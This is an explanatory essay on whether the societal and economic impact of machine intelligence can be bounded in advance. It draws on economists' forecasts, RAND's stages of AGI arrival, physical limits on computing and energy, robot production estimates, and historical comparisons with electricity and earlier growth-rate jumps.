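# Whether the impact of machine intelligence on society can be bounded before it arrives

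## What it would mean to bound the impact of machine intelligence

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), consists of computer systems that do work that used to require human thought. Bounding its impact on society means stating in advance a limit that the impact will not exceed, or will exceed only with a stated probability. A bound is weaker than a prediction. An engineer who cannot predict how many lorries will be on a bridge next Tuesday can still work out how many would fit and design the bridge to hold that number. Governments could similarly use a limit on AI's impact when making decisions now about schools or pensions, even if they knew little else about the coming decades.

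Some writers hold that nobody can bound the impact of machine intelligence. They usually argue that the change now under way has no precedent in human experience, and that no one can therefore say beforehand how widely, strongly or intricately it will change society. A person can accept either idea and reject the other, and some prominent writers do.

### The claim and a denial

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth).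 He explained in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, later turned much the same thought into a general argument against prediction. But a person can know how much coal a factory receives without knowing how its engine works, so being unable to guess the design of later machines does not by itself make their effects on society unpredictable.

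Henry Kissinger, a historian and former US secretary of state, asked in The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) what would follow from machines that apply their knowledge to "ends for which there may be no category of human understanding", and whether human history might go the way of the Incas when they faced the Spanish. *The Metamorphosis* (2019), which he wrote for the same magazine with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google's parent company, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, says the challenge of absorbing AI into an existing culture "has no precedent" and calls a machine that assists or surpasses people in mental labour "unique in human history". It also names the passage from the medieval to the modern period as the nearest precedent, and the Incas are a precedent of a kind too. "Unprecedented" in these essays seems to mean that no past case matches closely,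 which leaves open how much we can learn from a looser match.

"No one can foresee those futures!" the economist Tyler Cowen wrote of AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He reasoned that AI resembles earlier revolutions, and that nobody at the start of the printing press or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Yet five months later, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he offered a best guess, stressing the word "guess", that advanced AI would add a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual US growth. He has kept to that estimate. According to a talk summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected growth to rise from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, and no further because of "human bottlenecks".

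Cowen's two positions are consistent if we can foresee the total size of a revolution but not its details. An insurer, for example, can estimate fairly well how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. But the insurer has records of earlier fires. Without such records, the total is as uncertain as the details unless something else limits it, which is why the argument over precedent matters.

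Cowen also argued from his agnosticism that, since every specific scenario is unlikely, the possibility of an AI catastrophe should not impress anyone very much. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon. Alexander's argument is stronger, because ignorance widens the range of outcomes a person should take seriously and gives no reason to treat the bad ones as unlikely.

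Robin Hanson, another economist, rejects the claim. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple growth model to derive what he calls "conservative estimates" of the economic implications. His later book *The Age of Em* describes at length a society in which software copies of human minds do most of the work, and a review on the blog Slate Star Codex quotes him disagreeing with those who see "little point in trying to foresee the non-immediate future". Fitch's interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, gives his odds of a completely accurate forecast as less than one in a thousand. Those odds are consistent with his position, because a forecaster can get nearly every detail wrong and still have the growth rate inside the range.

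### Scope, magnitude and complexity

People who call the impact unboundable often treat three questions as one. One question is scope, or which activities, institutions and groups machine intelligence changes. Kissinger and his co-authors expected AI to unsettle nuclear deterrence. They also expected digital companions to ease the loneliness of the old and perhaps to become, for many children, a more important source of knowledge than parents or teachers. These examples span a wide scope, but the number of areas affected does not measure how much any of them changes.

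Magnitude is the size of the effect on a stated measure, such as yearly growth in output. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, gave the example of growth in output per person jumping from roughly 2 per cent a year, its twentieth-century rate, to 20 per cent for ten years. Output would multiply by about 6.2, which would take some ninety years at the old rate. The speaker doubted that economists' models can work so far outside historical experience. The choice of measure also matters, because a technology might barely change output growth and still change who has a job.

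Complexity is the extent to which effects interact, feed back and produce further effects. Good (1962) described an example in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Intelligent machines help to eliminate disease, and the population grows too large. They design cheap robots, and people lose their work. The machines must then offer political and economic advice "in order to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". Each step is easy to understand, but the advice would change the conditions that started the chain, so anyone estimating the final effect on employment would have to work through the chain again.

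A limit on how much AI will add to economic growth does not limit how many professions will have to reorganise themselves, and the growth rate could not be worked out from a complete list of those professions. Cowen, for example, expects AI to have wide effects and "overturn most of our apple carts", but he puts its addition to growth at half a percentage point or less.

### Kinds of bound

Limits differ in the support they need. A hard ceiling is an upper bound that follows from a law of nature or from an identity (a statement true by definition). For example, AI cannot take over more than all of the tasks that people now do for pay. This limit is true by definition, so it needs no precedent and no discovery will overturn it.

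A floor is a lower bound, the least that will happen. Good offered one in 1962, three years before he called the transformation unimaginable. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but allowed that it might reach one, leaving people with machines "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval" and similar work. He thought even these machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods, and search engines and electronic trading have since proved him right. He was less accurate about timing, guessing that the full development, with machines tackling the hardest problems of science, would come in 1978.

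A probability interval gives two values and the chance that the outcome will fall between them, for example "There is a 90 per cent chance that US growth will average between 1 and 5 per cent in the 2030s". Cowen's estimate of a quarter to half a point gives two values but no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether an extra full point would astonish Cowen or only mildly surprise him. Probability intervals need support from past cases, a model or somebody's judgement, and they are the kind of bound most open to the objection that AI has no precedent. A single result outside an interval does not refute the forecaster, but many such results do.

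The fourth kind is the conditional bound, such as "if AI can do X by 2030, growth stays below Y." *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposed a loose one, that AI "stays bounded" as long as computing power, energy and data remain scarce. A conditional bound lets people who disagree about whether the condition will be met agree about what would follow if it were. But it leaves the first question open, and if the condition is never met, events will neither confirm nor refute the bound.

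Forecasters can also bound one part of a range and leave another open. Makrehchi reviewed seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concluded that AI is "predictable in its median effects" but carries "singularity-class tail risks". In effect, he bounds the middle of the distribution but not its extreme end, which would give little help to a planner worried mainly about extreme outcomes.

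Any bound is safe if it is loose enough, but a useful one has to exclude something that a serious person expects. AI certainly cannot eliminate more than 100 per cent of present jobs, for example. In mid-2026 the *Wall Street Journal* asked sixteen leading economists about AI's net effect on employment. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half of them expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. The 100 per cent limit is consistent with all sixteen answers, so it does not help a minister plan unemployment insurance.

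How tight a bound must be depends on the decision, and a bound on growth rates must be very tight. Cowen's arithmetic starts from a US income per person of nearly $80,000. After fifty years, that becomes almost $215,000 at 2 per cent growth and almost $275,000 at 2.5 per cent. A bound that is loose by half a percentage point therefore leaves annual income per person uncertain by some $60,000 at the end of that period.

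### Capability, deployment and transformation

A bound also has to specify what it is that will or will not have happened by a given date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, blame much of the confusion in this field on forecasters who leave that unclear. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mostly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They divide its arrival into three stages:

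- Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Laboratory tests may not settle whether this has happened, since they measure narrow tasks better than broad competence.
- Operational deployment is the point at which developers and firms have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, while broad social effects have yet to appear.
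- The onset of societal transformation is the point at which the ability begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

The waits between stages can be long. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. They therefore warn against assuming that the historical gaps will hold. However, ChatGPT's growth only shows how fast a product can reach users. A fast launch need not shorten the delay seen with electricity, between adoption and a visible gain in output.

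Sorting forecasts by stage resolves some disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other a transformation. RAND's researchers cite a similar split in a survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to the need for deployment as well as capability, but they also list the same 69-year gap among the effects of question wording, so it is poor evidence for how long deployment takes. Other disagreements remain, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

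An upper limit on what systems can do is roughly an upper limit on what they will do in use. A lower limit on what they can do does not carry over to use, because regulators, trade unions or habit may keep people doing a job that a system could do.

Machine intelligence has already partly arrived. Firms widely use AI for work such as coding and customer service, so both capability and deployment are here for those tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who are associated with the view of AI as a normal technology, wrote that systems had progressed rapidly wherever success is easy to verify, and that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They saw a widening gap on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They expect human and organisational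 change to set the pace of the transformation. That stage is still mostly ahead, and the economic effects measured so far do not settle how large the transformation will be.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement through the organisers' press notice, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which printed the text in full. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could drive" a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now.

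"May" and "could" assert a possibility. The text gives no growth rate or probability, and it sets no upper or lower bound. Axios attributed the breadth of support to wording that was "tight and vague", and the list of signatories supports that explanation. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, signed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, described him as the field's most rigorous sceptic of AI productivity claims. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, one of the organisers, had earlier said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. Cowen also signed, a month after repeating his estimate of half a point. He need not have changed his mind, since a modest central estimate is compatible with the possibility of a far larger effect.

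Individual signatories differed in tone. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought it "highly plausible that AI will drastically transform our economies". Michael Spence, another of the laureates, stressed "a high level of uncertainty about the magnitude and timing of the impacts". In August, the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* summarised an article from that journal in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The article's author expected AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

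As this spread of opinion shows, economists had not agreed by the summer of 2026 on how large the impact would be. Their disagreement does not show that the impact has no limit, and none of the signatories quoted here made that claim. Without an agreed limit, people used the same uncertainty to argue for opposing policies. Tom Cunningham, an organiser who works at the AI evaluation group METR, said that "we are driving in the fog" and took this as a reason for a coordinated effort to understand what is coming. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing" and added that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. A credible low ceiling on the disruption would strengthen Cochrane's case for waiting, while a high floor would strengthen the case for preparing now.

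## Upper limits from physics, energy and hardware

Physicists have at least twice ruled out a disaster before an unprecedented event by reasoning from what they knew about matter and energy. If similar arguments could bound the effects of machine intelligence, the lack of a close historical match would matter much less.

### The atmosphere and the colliders

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that its heat would start nuclear fusion in the air and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this in Los Alamos report LA-602. The wartime calculations may have differed in detail.

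The three physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with how fast hot electrons would radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that any two that touched would react, and that all the energy released would stay on the spot. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air that far, and another kind of energy loss would then stop the reaction.

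They still ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls their refutation fairly definitive, but points out that they gave no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

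The other case concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Standard theory holds that such black holes would decay almost instantly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined what would happen if that theory were wrong. Cosmic rays strike the Earth with collision energies above 100 teraelectronvolts, compared with at most 14 in the collider, so the Earth has already survived many collisions more energetic than the collider's.

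This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it carried no electric charge, it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the collider might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. On those assumptions, any black hole able to consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

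### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that the public needs a different number, the probability of disaster whether or not the reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

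where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first product is just under one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is therefore slightly more than one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

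Lowering the report's own figure hardly changes this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a collider risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. With that figure and the same two guesses about flaws, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. An influential safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, needed about thirty steps. A one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall. Five years after the Brookhaven collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. It had counted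 the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk stayed tiny.

The risk if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. Someone who put it at one in a billion would get a total of about one in a billion, which matches the report's figure. The total therefore depends on a judgement that the formula cannot provide. More arguments help if they are independent, because all of them would then have to fail together. The collider case had several such layers, since the argument based on the stars is needed only if black holes do not decay.

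Physicists working on something dangerous can still make large errors. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese trawler.

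Ord and colleagues, like many histories of the bomb, wrongly attribute the designers' error to leaving out a reaction involving lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield in modern Los Alamos calculations, and that Livermore's separate computer codes gave similar results. They suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. The lithium-7 example therefore no longer holds, but the general point is stronger because experts repeated a mistaken account of their own error for decades.

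The Bravo prediction also differed from the bound on atmospheric fusion because it was an estimate of the yield, which could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were uncertain, so many of the errors they might have made would not have changed their conclusion.

### What these arguments had to work with

The atmospheric calculation relied on known laws of energy gain and loss. The collider argument also had a natural analogue in cosmic rays. Both concerned a single outcome that anyone would recognise.

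The laws of physics limit how much computing a given supply of energy can support, but no law connects an amount of computing with an amount of social change. The nearest natural analogue is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. It shows that human-level thought is physically possible on very little power, so it supports a lower bound on what machines might eventually do, but not an upper one. Other civilisations that had built thinking machines long ago could provide evidence of their effects, but nobody has observed one. "Society is transformed" is also a vague outcome, because unlike "the atmosphere burns", its truth depends on what people choose to measure. Physical arguments therefore have to start with narrower quantities, such as operations performed, energy used or robots built.

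### The minimum energy of computing

The best-known hard limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information unavoidably uses energy. A computer erases a bit (a single 0 or 1) whenever it overwrites a memory cell without keeping a record of what was there. Each erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, a figure Sharma (2026) also calculates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

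The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to erase 6 × 10³⁸ bits at Landauer's minimum.

To compare this with real computers, we need to know how many erasures one floating-point operation takes, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI systems perform in vast numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that an efficient chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation on 4-bit numbers. The table assumes that each switch erases one bit, that the computer runs at room temperature, and that all 485 terawatt-hours go into calculation and none into cooling.

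| Efficiency | Operations per joule | Operations per year on 485 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Typical in real use in 2026 (Sharma) | 10¹² | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Limit for present chip technology (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10³³ |
| Landauer's limit, 3,000 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Landauer's limit, 30 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³⁷ |

Landauer's limit is about 100,000 to 10 million times present efficiency. This comparison exaggerates the gap, perhaps by a factor of ten, because much present computing uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which take more energy per operation.

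Sharma uses the brain as a rough yardstick. Published estimates of its speed run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even with the highest of these estimates and the lower of the two Landauer limits, the electricity that data centres already use could power computation equivalent to some 64 billion brains, or about eight for every living person. Sharma warns that matching the brain's speed does not reproduce a mind, but a limit this high still rules out almost nothing that anyone seriously expects.

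Ho and colleagues' limit is tighter because they count the heat lost in the wires between transistors and the extra energy that a switch needs to work reliably. They put it about 200 times above the peak efficiency of chips in 2023. (The table shows a wider gap because real workloads fall well short of peak efficiency.) The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach the limit in about twenty years. The limit would be useful if it held for all hardware, but it applies only to the current kind of chip. Engineers could in principle build reversible circuits, which avoid erasing bits and so would not be bound by Landauer's minimum either.

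A limit on operations also does not limit useful results. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a language model needs around a trillion operations to produce one token, a word or part of a word. No law of physics fixes that number. A better program might produce an equally good token with a tenth of the operations, and so produce ten times as many tokens with the same electricity.

### How long growth can last

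Physical arguments set firmer limits on how long growth can continue. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* starts from a world economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

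Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky found this implausible and wrote a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The number of atoms sets a hard ceiling on the quantity of physical goods, but it limits their value only if a single atom cannot be worth several times the whole present economy. That premise is very plausible, though it is not a law of physics.

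Energy supply sets an earlier limit. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would exceed the sunlight in about 460 years. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) combines economic and physical models and finds that, across a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either never constrains growth or does so within a few hundred years. Neither result helps a government plan for the 2030s.

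### Grid connections, chips and memory

Over the next few years, the supply of equipment matters much more than thermodynamics. Data centres used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, so there is plenty in principle, but getting it to a particular site is harder. Developers in the United States are waiting so long for grid connections that many plan to burn gas on site. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. To keep its power reliable, a site that generates its own electricity from gas has to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than it uses.

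Chip supply is another constraint. The IEA reported that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing had tightened over the previous year. Within six months, a shortage had developed in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and the agency expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. In its central projection, data centres use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, while use by those built for AI triples. The agency judged that the bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely in the near term.

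These constraints limit only the speed of expansion, and only for a time. The IEA estimated that the largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. This spending gives suppliers a strong reason to build more turbines and memory plants. The agency also said demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

More efficient software and hardware can ease energy constraints faster than new power stations can. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If every power station on Earth supplied only data centres, they would have about 65 times as much electricity as they used in 2025. Two more years of tenfold efficiency gains would let them run any fixed task 100 times as often on the same electricity.

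People tend to use more AI when it gets cheaper. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a leading model that cost about a tenth of the usual amount to run. According to *Photons = Tokens*, demand then grew so much that total energy use did not fall. Newer uses, such as making video or doing long tasks independently, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Even an accurate forecast of electricity use is therefore a poor guide to how much work AI will do.

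### Factories and robots

Robots cannot be copied like software, so physical production gives the clearest limits on speed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and money were unlimited.

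A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers took the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden surges in demand, including those for tanks and aircraft in the Second World War and for drones in the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

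They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. In that case, they consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A rate above 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Even 15 million robots running day and night would work about as many hours as 63 million people with 40-hour weeks, which is less than 2 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the estimates are right, humanoid robots will not replace most manual workers by 2030, whatever happens to AI software before then. This is one of the few physical limits that would help a labour ministry. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. The limit also does not cover office work or other machines, such as robotic arms and driverless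 vehicles.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is about how fast industry could grow if robots could do all the work, including building more robots. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, but with such robots, industry could produce its own workforce. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder then applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reinvesting its own products, and found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The start would be slower because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist, and overall production would take several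 years to double for the first time.

An earlier essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, also concludes that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both analyses assume machines can take over all the labour. Both would overestimate the speed if some essential tasks could not be automated, as in many economists' growth models. Binder's figure is also not an upper limit, because it assumes the production methods of 2017, and Binder expects better methods to allow faster growth. Physical arguments therefore rule out neither an economy whose output of goods doubles every year nor one that keeps growing at 2 per cent.

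Energy limits do rule out industrial output doubling every year for very long. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, producers of bulk materials cannot expect the enormous energy savings still possible in computing, because their processes are already fairly close to the thermodynamic minimum. Doubling the output of metal and plastic would therefore take nearly twice as much energy. If world energy use doubled every year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about thirteen years, compared with 460 years at the present pace of growth. By then, industry would be using more than 8,000 times as much energy as today, so this limit would come far too late to be reassuring.

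None of these calculations limits how far the effects of AI could spread, because a use of AI that takes little energy can affect a great many people. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. The switch would change how billions of people find information, and it might take readers from newspapers and income from the websites that supply the answers. Those websites might then close or start charging, which would leave the AI systems with less to draw on.

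## Comparisons with earlier revolutions

History might bound the impact of machine intelligence where physics sets no useful limit. For a simpler example, suppose a city wants to know how late its new metro line will open. A forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, such as all the metro lines that European cities have built since 1980. The forecaster then counts the outcomes. If 30 of 40 lines opened late, and two of those opened more than six years late, the base rates are 75 per cent for a delay and 5 per cent for a very long one. Finally, the forecaster adjusts these figures for anything unusual about the new line, such as soft ground. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the outside view, because the forecaster begins by ignoring the details of the plan.

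The method produces a probability interval that depends on the class chosen. A rail line might also be classed as a tunnel under a river, a project by a particular contractor or a public work begun just before an election. Each class has its own base rate, and the records do not show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class contains closer matches but fewer of them.

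The problem of choosing a reference class is severe for AI. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computing. The nuclear comparison suggests a small chance of irreversible catastrophe, the industrial one suggests long-run growth after a painful period of displacement, and the computing one suggests cheap tools for everybody and a few dominant producers. Makrehchi regards the three as complementary, which is reasonable for a list of concerns. But anyone who wants a single figure, such as a growth rate, has to choose among the comparisons or weigh them.

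### Electricity and the forty-year delay

Economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example. Edison's lamp dates from 1879, yet in 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. These figures come from *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), a newsletter essay about David's work.

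In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn the same shafts, or shorter ones that each drove a group of machines. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then be arranged in the order that materials moved through the plant. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. One department could also stop for alterations while the others kept working. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

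Owners waited because their old factories still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable. Electricity did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the result as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour or capital. In US manufacturing, TFP grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

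This history suggests limits on both the speed and the size of the impact. Forty years passed between the electric lamp and the productivity surge of the 1920s. In that decade, TFP across the whole private economy rose by about 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives an average of about 1.4 per cent a year for 1890 to 1966. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but TFP seems to have grown about half a percentage point a year faster in electricity's best decade than over the long run. Cowen expects AI to add about as much.

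Neither limit is firm. The start of the forty years depends on which event counts as AI's equivalent of the lamp. The surge was due in the 1990s if that event was the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which founded the field, but is due in the 2060s if it was the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The size of electricity's surge also depended on wages. The United States closed itself to mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. David and Wright argue that expensive labour and cheap electricity together produced the surge, so electricity alone might have produced a smaller one.

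It is also unclear what else belongs in the class. Some economists include waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright worried that history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The base rate for large effects would be lower with a long list of minor technologies than with a short list of famous ones.

The comparison has produced one successful forecast. In 1990, when computers had spread widely but productivity was growing slowly, David argued from the history of electricity that the gains were still to come. US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, although the boom lasted only about ten years. In 2000 David still expected the full change to take "decades, rather than years", and warned that a new technology might not improve productivity at all while firms were still trying approaches that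 would fail.

### Jumps in the growth rate

Other writers compare AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, after which the world economy grew much faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years among foragers and every 909 years among farmers, and doubles every 6.3 years in a fully industrial economy. He treated his own time as a slow transition from farming to industry, with output doubling about every 15 years.

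Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 246, and industry sped it up by a further factor of about 144. Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by 144 gives a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. A comparison with the much earlier growth of animal brains gives 2.1 weeks.

The agreement among these figures is misleading. Another model in Hanson's paper adds four growth curves together and fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. In that model the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years, a difference of a factor of 80.

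Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The preferred model forecast that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold. The model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but dated the transition to industry forty years too late. Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than timing. The check covers only the continuation of a change that had already begun by 1900, so it provides little evidence about whether the method could predict a new one.

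At that pace, energy use would reach the limit set by sunlight in about six months, unless output came to need far less energy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) repeats Hanson's figures but places little weight on them. He believes there are better reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously than curves fitted to economic history.

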